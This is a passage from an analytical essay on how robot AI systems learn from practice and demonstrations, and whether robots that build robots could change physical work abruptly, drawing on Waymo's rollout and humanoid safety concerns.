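In that sense, a machine can learn a good deal about the physical world without a body, as Astra's success at sorting and navigation suggests (assuming OpenAI didn't train it on robot data). A defender of the embodiment view could reply that Astra relies on the bodily experience of the people who wrote the text and took the photographs it was trained on. That is true, but it also means that someone else's experience can replace one's own.

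There is still a good argument that somebody has to act. A person who only watches might notice that the rooster crows before sunrise, but finding out whether the crowing causes the sunrise requires silencing the rooster. The learner doesn't have to run the experiment itself. A recording of someone else's experiment would be enough, if it includes what they did as well as what happened.

A skilled operator's demonstrations rarely contain the mistakes a robot makes. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to let a robot act and learn from the results, and that reason doesn't depend on any theory of meaning.

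### New algorithms or old ones?

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that future AI systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They think that learning from human data is reaching its limits, because a system that imitates people can't easily discover what people don't know. The systems they propose would learn over long periods, with rewards based on what actually happened. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can judge the recipe better than someone who has only read it.

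One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that attempts proofs, which a proof checker then accepts or rejects. AlphaProof has no body, so their claim is about feedback. They want researchers to return to established parts of reinforcement learning, such as exploration and estimates of long-term value, and improve them rather than look for a new kind of algorithm.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, proposes instead that a system should learn to predict how the physical world will change and then plan by comparing the predicted results of its possible actions. It should predict a compressed description of the scene rather than every pixel, since the exact movement of each leaf on a tree is unpredictable and rarely matters. RoboJEPA is a model of this kind.

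LeCun's proposal gives much less importance to the learner's own actions. A model can learn most of what it needs for prediction by watching, and RoboJEPA learned the effects of actions from recordings of other people's robots. The choice of what to predict is a real change from a language model, but training a network to predict missing or future data is an established method, and so is planning with a predictive model. Both proposals would continue existing methods, although they would change what developers use computation for.

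### How π∗0.6 practises

π∗0.6, which Physical Intelligence presented in November 2025, is the best example of a large robot model that learns from its own attempts (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). It starts as a VLA trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then learns from extra demonstrations of the task. The robot then practises, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake.

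Next comes the hard part, which is to work out which actions helped. If a robot spends three minutes making an espresso and then spills it, most of what it did may have been fine. Amin and colleagues therefore train a second network, the value function, to estimate from the camera images how long the robot still needs to succeed. Every step costs 1 point and a failed attempt costs a large penalty, so a higher value means that success is closer. The advantage of an action is

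$$A = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where $r_{t'}$ is the reward at each of the next $N$ steps, and $V(o_t)$ is the estimated value of the situation $o_t$.

Suppose we count in seconds instead of steps, and the value function estimates that the robot needs 60 more seconds. Two seconds later the estimate is 50, so the robot has made ten seconds of progress in two, and the advantage is −2 − 50 + 60 = 8. If the robot had fumbled the cup and the new estimate were 75, the advantage would be −2 − 75 + 60 = −17.

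The software then gives each recorded action a text label, "Advantage: positive" if the advantage is above a threshold for that task and "Advantage: negative" if it isn't. An operator's corrections are always labeled positive. The policy trains on all the recordings, good and bad, to reproduce each action given its label. When the robot is operating, the policy receives the positive label. The quality notes in the later π0.7 work in much the same way.

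Practice more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour on the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except folding varied laundry. In separate demonstrations, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

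Most of the gain in output must come from speed. Halving the failure rate from 20% to 10%, for example, would raise output by only an eighth. To double output, the robot would also have to make its attempts nearly 1.8 times as fast.

Operators' corrections could have contributed to the espresso gain, so that result doesn't show how much the robot learned from its own attempts. Two other tests used no corrections. In the first, which used T-shirts and shorts, output rose by half after two rounds of 300 attempts each. In the second, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often got it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. These are all the company's own results, but the two tests are good evidence that practice alone can remove a specific mistake.

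Amin and colleagues say the foundations of this kind of learning have been known for decades, citing Sutton's own textbook. They describe their method as a new combination of existing components. The combination seems to matter, because PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that language-model developers also use, learned far less from the same recordings.

### Who has to do the acting?

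In each round, Amin and colleagues retrain from the original pretrained parameters rather than from those of the policy that made the latest attempts, because this avoids gradual drift. The new network therefore learns from recordings of attempts it never made, and it becomes better than the network that made them.

This is a problem for the view that the learner itself must act. The attempts were essential, because no one else would have made the same mistakes, but any network of the same design could have learned from the recordings. A loop of acting and learning changes which data exist, but it doesn't obviously turn the network into a different kind of system.

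The loop can still change what a robot achieves. Amin and colleagues note that a policy which only imitates can't do better than its demonstrations, whereas practice can in principle take it beyond them. But their robot mostly repeats what it would have done anyway, with a little random variation, and depends on people to show it anything very different. This helps it get faster and more reliable, but is a poor way to discover a technique that nobody has thought of. A robot that found such a technique through practice would be the strongest evidence for a new kind of ability, and Amin and colleagues don't report one.

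### One video and no retraining

Other systems also learn new tasks in context, as Astra did from examples in its prompt. *Introducing S1*, an August 2026 announcement by the American robotics company Skild AI, describes a model that is shown its task in a video of someone doing it. In one example, employees recorded a person potting a plant, and the robot began potting 11 minutes after the recording started. Skild AI says the model had never trained on the task.

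On a set of unfamiliar tasks, S1 completed an average of 66% of the steps, while a version given its task in words instead of video completed 9%. Both had trained on the same data, up to 100,000 hours. But a video of someone making pour-over coffee contains far more information than an instruction to make it, so part of the gap comes from the prompt rather than from the robot's ability to learn.

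The 66% also doesn't show how often S1 can finish a job unaided, as The Rundown AI points out. When the robot failed at a step, a person stepped in so that it could attempt the next one. By the same calculation as for the ten-step coffee, a robot with a 66% success rate at each step would finish a ten-step job only 1.6% of the time.

Retraining still works better when there is enough data. Skild AI found that the version instructed in words needed about 380 demonstrations of a new task to match S1's single video, and reached 86% with 2,000. Another company, Generalist, retrains its model only slightly. The Rundown AI reports that Generalist's model reached 83% after ten small parameter updates based on five minutes of data, though on different tasks.

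### Pressing an elevator button

Astra can also learn in context from a record of its own earlier success. He, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra*, a study from Huawei, had it drive a two-armed robot to an elevator and press the call button. They varied what Astra could read before and during the attempt. These are the mean times in simulation, with three attempts per row, all of them successful:

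| What Astra received | Mean time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Only the basic controls | 1,025 |
| A description of the robot's body in words | 1,160 |
| Files with the exact shape of the robot and its joints | 580 |
| The same files and the position of the cameras | 437 |
| A written summary of an earlier success | 878 |
| The summary and images | 851 |
| The summary, images and a matching record of every movement | 321 |
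| The record of movements and all the files about the body | 289 |

The full body files cut the time by 57.4%, and the full record of an earlier success cut it by 68.6%, but Astra still needed more than five minutes to press a button.

With three attempts per condition, every attempt with the movement record was faster than every attempt without it. If the record made no difference, that would still happen one time in 20. In a further test, the robot's starting point was moved by 10 to 100 cm, in nine different ways, and the record helped every time. This result is more convincing because luck alone would produce it about one time in 500.

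The record saved time mainly because Astra no longer had to search for a good arm position. It copied the joint angles that had worked before and then used the cameras to steer the base. The files about the body also helped, because Astra used them to write programs that calculated where a given set of joint angles would put the hand. A person learns the length of their arm by using it, but Astra could read the robot's arm length from a file, as long as the file gave exact numbers rather than a description in words.

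On a real robot, files from the simulation cut the time by 53.0%, and experience from it by 49.9%. Touching the button counted as success because the button was too stiff to press reliably. The old experience also misled Astra in two of the three attempts, when Astra first moved left, as it had in the simulation, and then had to go back to the right.

### What stays learned

Astra did not retain experience between attempts on its own in the elevator study. Each attempt began in a fresh session, and He and colleagues chose which record to provide. S1 likewise needs the video in its prompt. Physical Intelligence announced in March 2026 that it had given its models a memory for tasks longer than ten minutes, but remembering what happened earlier in a task is different from improving at it over time.

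The system in *Teach and Grow*, which also uses Astra, does keep what it learns, but outside the network, whose parameters never change. It turns a few demonstrations into small reusable programs, such as one for grasping a container and checking that the grasp holds. It adds programs that pass a test to a library and keeps notes about failures and repairs in a separate memory. Nie, Liu and Wang, who built it, report that the stored programs later improved performance on related tasks.

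A library lets a person inspect or replace one skill without affecting the others. It also shifts the work to the person or system that decides which skills to keep. When Astra controlled the robot without any teaching, it completed some tasks, but not reliably enough for Nie, Liu and Wang to keep the behaviour.

They also propose a scaling law for experience:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{future}}(X) = \mathcal{E}_\infty + A X^{-\alpha}$$

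Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{future}}$ is the expected error on related future tasks, $X$ is the amount of experience that the robot can still find and use, $\mathcal{E}_\infty$ is the error that remains however much experience the robot accumulates, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants. They call this a hypothesis and say it can be tested by keeping the models fixed and measuring the error as experience grows. If the law held, robots would improve steadily as they worked, without retraining.

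π∗0.6 does store its improvement in the network's parameters, but it doesn't learn while it works. The robots collect a batch of attempts, people label the results and reset the scene, and engineers then retrain a separate specialist for each task. Amin and colleagues chose batches for convenience and consider continuous updating a promising next step. It would raise a problem that their method avoids by restarting from the pretrained parameters each time, because a robot that keeps adjusting the same network can also lose skills that it already had.

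## Could familiar algorithms still change physical work abruptly?

A robot that helps to build robots, unlike one that folds shirts, adds to the number of robots, and the new robots can help to build more. If this process became self-sustaining, physical work could change abruptly even though every robot ran on a familiar algorithm and improved only gradually.

### Robots that build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they wrote for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They assume that AI has taken over cognitive work and ask how quickly physical production could follow. They expect three stages.

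In the first, AI systems direct human workers. Someone who has never wired a house might do it by following step-by-step instructions through an earpiece. Davidson and Hadshar argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, without robots. That is a lot to expect, because if a third of all workers now did physical jobs and everyone else joined them, the physical workforce would only triple, and each worker would still have to produce more than three times as much as before.

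In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the human workers, and factories build the machines for further factories. Davidson and Hadshar think present physical technology would be good enough for this, once AI does all the thinking. The third stage depends on technology that nobody has. Davidson and MacAskill call it atomically precise manufacturing in a later podcast conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?* The term means building things with control over the position of individual atoms.

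They also argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. This is plausible because two identical factories make twice as much as one, whereas a second research program that finds the same idea as the first adds nothing.

The arithmetic of the second stage is short. Let $K$ be the number of robots, $y$ the output of one robot in a year, measured in the cost of a robot, $s$ the share of output that the owners reinvest in robots, and $\delta$ the share of robots that wear out each year. Then

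$$\frac{dK}{dt} = (s\,y - \delta)\,K, \qquad K(t) = K_0\,e^{(s y - \delta)t}.$$

Suppose a robot produces output worth its own cost each year ($y = 1$), the owners reinvest half of that output in new robots, and 10% of the robots wear out each year. The stock then grows at a continuous rate of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, or 40% a year, and doubles in $\ln 2/0.4$, or about 1.7 years. After ten years there are about 55 times as many robots as at the start.

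The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| What changes | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 1.7 years |
| 25% of the robots wear out each year | 25% | 2.8 years |
| A robot takes two years to produce its own cost | 15% | 4.6 years |
| A robot takes five years to produce its own cost | 0% | never |
| Two years pass between reinvestment and the finished robot | 22% | 3.1 years |

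A robot that earns back its cost in five years is a respectable investment, but in this example such robots build only enough new ones to replace those that wear out. Whether there is an explosion therefore depends mostly on $y$, which is determined by how fast and reliably a robot works and how much it costs. Nobody has measured $y$ for a general-purpose robot that builds robots, because no such robot exists.

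Even at 40% a year, growth in the number of robots would look slow for a long time. Going from 100,000 robots to 100 million would take about 20 years, and half of the increase would come in roughly the last two. By AI Impacts' measure, an exponential trend contains no jump once the trend is clear, but someone who lost their job in those last two years would call the change sudden.

Growth this fast would also be unusual for complicated hardware. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) singles out SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket as a technology whose growth surprised him. Its cumulative launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, which he puts at 38% a year. A continuous growth rate of 40% comes to 49% a year, so the robots would have to grow faster than Falcon 9 launches did, and for much longer.

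Davidson and MacAskill go further and discuss a case for weekly doubling. With the same reinvestment and wear, a machine would have to produce output worth about 72 times its own cost each year. Better control of today's robot arms can't achieve that, so the weekly figure is little evidence of what familiar algorithms could do.

### The last tenth of the work

Most real processes contain some work that the new machines can't do. If they speed up a share $p$ of a process by a factor $s$ (no longer the reinvestment share), the whole process speeds up by

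$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{1 - p + p/s}.$$

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose building a robot takes 100 hours, one step after another, and machines can do 90 of those hours' work 20 times as fast. Those 90 hours shrink to 4.5, so the total falls to 14.5 hours, a speed-up of about 7. Even if the machines were infinitely fast, the other 10 hours would remain, so automating 90% of a process can speed it up at most tenfold.

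This limit applies only to the time it takes to build one robot, and a company can build many at once. The effect on growth depends on what the remaining 10% consists of. If it is time spent waiting for concrete to set or an official to sign a permit, it slows growth without stopping it, as in the last row of the table. If it is human labour, so that each robot still needs a tenth of the human work it used to, output can rise only tenfold once there are no more workers to hire. The explosion therefore requires almost complete automation, while partial automation gives one large increase.

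Reliability largely determines how much human labour remains. Suppose a robot attempts one task a minute, and a person needs two minutes to fix each failure. Dyna reports an 87% success rate for DYNA-2 at customers' sites. At that rate, the robot needs about 16 minutes of help an hour, so one person can look after fewer than four robots. At 99%, one person can look after 50, and at 99.9%, 500. If each robot works as fast as a person, a fixed number of people can increase output by at most those same factors. High reliability is harder to achieve on long jobs because every step has to succeed.

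Raw materials and electricity seem less likely to stop the process early on. A billion robots weighing 70 kg each would weigh 70 million tonnes, while the world makes nearly two billion tonnes of steel a year. If each robot drew 500 watts around the clock, a billion of them would use roughly a seventh as much electricity as the world does now. That would require many new power stations, but they could plausibly be built over a couple of decades. These figures leave out the mines, smelters and factories that would also have to grow, which would probably need far more energy than the robots.

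Specialised parts are a more plausible bottleneck. The plants that make a robot's chips, magnets, bearings and gears take years to build and depend on suppliers of their own. If robots could assemble other robots but not make chips, the chip supply would soon limit how many they could build. Production would grow only as fast as the supply of the slowest-growing essential part, unless engineers found a substitute.

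### The case for gradual spread

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of an abrupt change. They separate invention (new methods, such as language models) from innovation (products built with those methods), adoption (a person or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider social process by which use spreads). A familiar algorithm could reach any of these stages at its own pace. Their scheme therefore allows a gap between method and effect, as Davidson and Hadshar's does, but they expect the gap to slow the effects.

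In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan lists "speed limits at every stage". To turn a method into a product, developers have to make it reliable as well as capable. Users then have to learn to use it, and firms, laws and social norms have to change. He also argues that learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to learn by doing. This ties innovation to adoption, because developers learn what goes wrong only after people start using the product. The argument is very convincing for robots, and Goldberg plans to collect data this way.

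His analogy is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor, kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to the machines, and gained little. The larger gains came decades later, when each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange the floor to suit the work.

The British magazine Prospect describes two of Narayanan and Kapoor's other examples. AI systems that hospitals tried for predicting conditions such as sepsis often failed in real use. Self-driving cars took much longer than expected because roads present so many unusual situations. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will take decades, not months, to transform most fields.

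Their critics mostly accept the evidence but dispute what follows from it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that benchmarks can mislead, that reliability lags behind capability and that safety-critical fields adopt technology slowly, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to make AI's impact sound smaller. The objection is fair, because a technology can spread slowly and still have far-reaching effects, as electrification did.

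*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan describes future AI systems to which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions. The post objects that such systems would hardly be "normal". This objection is partly about the word, but it also bears on speed. An AI system that could run a company could also redesign its factories and train its staff, so some of the speed limits might loosen.

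In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that integrating tools takes time even when people have instant access to them. They say they find little middle ground with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how technology changes society.

The part of their argument about slow diffusion does not apply to the industrial explosion. Slow diffusion is mainly a problem when thousands of separate firms have to decide to change. A single company or government that owned the mines, power stations and robot factories could expand without persuading anybody else to adopt anything. Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have an advantage here. Brooks's scorecard contains a historical case of a government acting as a single buyer. Germany first used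 the V-2 rocket in combat in September 1944, and launched 3,172 of them in the eight months before the war ended.

But a single owner can't make robots reliable just by ordering it. The V-2 also went through more than a thousand test launches first. A government might speed up permits and construction, but learning from failures would take about as long as before.

### The precedent of driverless cars

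Driverless cars are the best precedent, because they are robots that share public space with people and had to become reliable before anyone could sell them. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich. Twenty years later, a race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency, made the idea seem practical. Brooks rode in a forerunner of Google's Waymo taxis on a Californian freeway in 2012. Waymo opened rides without a driver to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, 33 years after the Munich demonstration.

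Many executives expected self-driving cars to arrive sooner. Brooks keeps a chart of twenty forecasts, made around 2017, of when they would arrive. The dates for eighteen had passed by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those eighteen came true.

Waymo then grew quickly, from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. If the tenfold rise took two years, the number of rides doubled about every seven months. Waymo operated in five cities at the end of 2025. It was in 13 metropolitan areas by 1 September 2026, according to Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026), and in 15 cities by November, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. The November article still gives "over 500,000" rides a week, so growth may have slowed, or Waymo may not have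 published a newer figure.

InsideEVs also reports that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, which would still be less than 0.01% of the about 260 million cars in the United States.

The driving software was only one of several things that set the pace. The cars still need people. Remote staff advise a car that gets stuck, which Brooks says is believed to happen every few miles, although the companies don't publish the rate. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but some of them asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. These requests were a small share of the work, but they came in faster than the staff could answer them, so waiting cars blocked the streets and the service stopped.

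Accidents and regulators matter as much. General Motors suspended its driverless taxi company, Cruise, in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. General Motors closed Cruise a year later. In November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The Bulgarian newspaper Сега reports in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) that the state's motor vehicle department acted after three of the cars drove into a construction zone and another had an encounter with the highway patrol the next day. Waymo then suspended paid freeway rides everywhere, including in states without a ban.

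Passengers don't always gain much either. KSAT's *Are driverless cars ‘Waymo’ or way less expensive?* (2026) compared rides to San Antonio's airport on one weekday morning. The driverless Waymo and the Uber both cost about $24. The drive usually takes about 15 minutes in light traffic, but the Waymo took 31 because it doesn't use freeways there.

Still, the effects may be less gradual for the workers most directly affected. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports data from the company Gridwise in which Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. The timing doesn't prove that Waymo is the cause, and drivers who work fewer hours would earn less anyway. But a decline caused by Waymo would fit the general pattern, in which a technology can have a negligible effect nationally and already matter a great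 deal in one trade in one city.

Narayanan and Kapoor can point to the 33 years, but someone who expects abrupt change can point to the tenfold rise that followed. I think that rise supports Davidson and Hadshar less than it seems to, because Waymo's taxis don't build more taxis, and its growth came from outside money, such as the $5.6 billion it raised to expand to new cities.

 

### How many robots are at work?

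There seems to be no reliable public count of general-purpose robots in paid work. Robots In Life's *Rodney Brooks Has Been Right About Humanoid Hype for 40 Years*, an unsigned blog article, puts the number of humanoids shipped at more than 15,000. Even if that figure is right, the number at work could be far lower, because shipped robots may be standing in laboratories, showrooms or warehouses.

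It is even harder to find out how independently they work. Tesla claims that its humanoid, Optimus, already performs tasks autonomously in its factories (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt Roomba maker iRobot*), but the claim is hard to evaluate without a number of robots or a success rate. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that humanoid companies had not demonstrated any practical work, that people remotely steered the robots in every live demonstration of handling objects, and that all plans for robots in customers' homes involved remote operators. He also described batteries that last minutes rather than hours.

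Some manufacturers were nearly as cautious. Brooks quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article from December 2025 in which Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, says his company has been trying to work out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work". Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s.

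These remarks predate π0.7, Astra's robot experiments and GR00T 2, so they may understate what robots can do now. They are better evidence about deployment, which changes more slowly. Dyna's own 87% is one of the few published figures from customers' sites. Specialised machines are much further along in deployment, and Ambi's have sorted 100 million packages.

### Ten years and three metres

In his 2025 essay, Brooks forecast that the first profitable humanoids "even with minimal dexterity" were more than ten years away. In his scorecard, he adds that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, although it may improve markedly.

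He bases this on the missing sense of touch and on how long technologies usually take to develop and spread. In his account, a research idea needs ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes twenty years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer because every copy needs materials, suppliers and customer support. He says reshaping an economy takes more than fifty years of large-scale use, but that doesn't seem to hold in every case, since container shipping, one of his own examples, arguably needed about half as long.

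His record is good, but he has been wrong in both directions. In 2018 he predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American sales no earlier than 2027, which he now considers far too optimistic. He also predicted that a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would not appear before 2032. By his own scoring, a service that looks and feels like this arrived eight years early, though with people helping remotely. If his forecast for profitable humanoids were too late by the same margin, they would arrive in the late 2020s.

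Brooks also advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot. A humanoid keeps its balance by correcting every wobble with powerful motors. When a correction fails, its stiff metal legs are already moving fast.

Small humanoids feel safe to stand next to, but this doesn't carry over to large ones. If every length of a robot grows by a factor $s$, its mass grows by $s^3$, so a robot twice as tall is eight times as heavy. Brooks concludes that it needs eight times the energy to move in the same way. For the fall itself the factor is even larger, because the weight also drops from twice the height:

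$$E = mgh \;\propto\; s^3 \cdot s = s^4$$

Doubling a robot's size multiplies the energy of a fall by 16. If a 70 kg robot's centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules, as much as a 7 kg bowling ball dropped from 8 metres. A half-size copy would release about 34 joules.

An emergency stop doesn't solve this problem because it cuts the power to the motors, as it does on industrial robots, and a balancing robot without power falls over. Lighter robots are safer, and Brooks notes that many manufacturers are moving toward them, but a light robot can't carry much or support an elderly person who leans on it.

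Keeping a 3-metre radius clear around each robot takes up 28 square metres of floor, which rules out most kitchens. Factories usually use a workcell, a closed-off area that people don't enter while the robot is running. A reader who appears to work for Agility Robotics commented on Brooks's essay that regulators already accept workcells for other robots, and described a two-year plan for a humanoid that could safely leave its cell. Brooks doubted this would happen soon. He expects successful "humanoids" to have wheels instead of legs.

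The danger of robots falling is no obstacle in a factory without people, which may not need humanoids anyway. *Toward deep automation* calls it naive to picture advanced manufacturing as halls full of humanoid robots working with their hands, and points out that the machines of the Industrial Revolution did not have to imitate a worker. The danger does limit the use of robots in homes, hospitals and partly automated workplaces, where people still do the tasks that robots can't. Factories would have to be partly automated before they reached Davidson and Hadshar's second stage, and that is when robots and people most need to share a floor.
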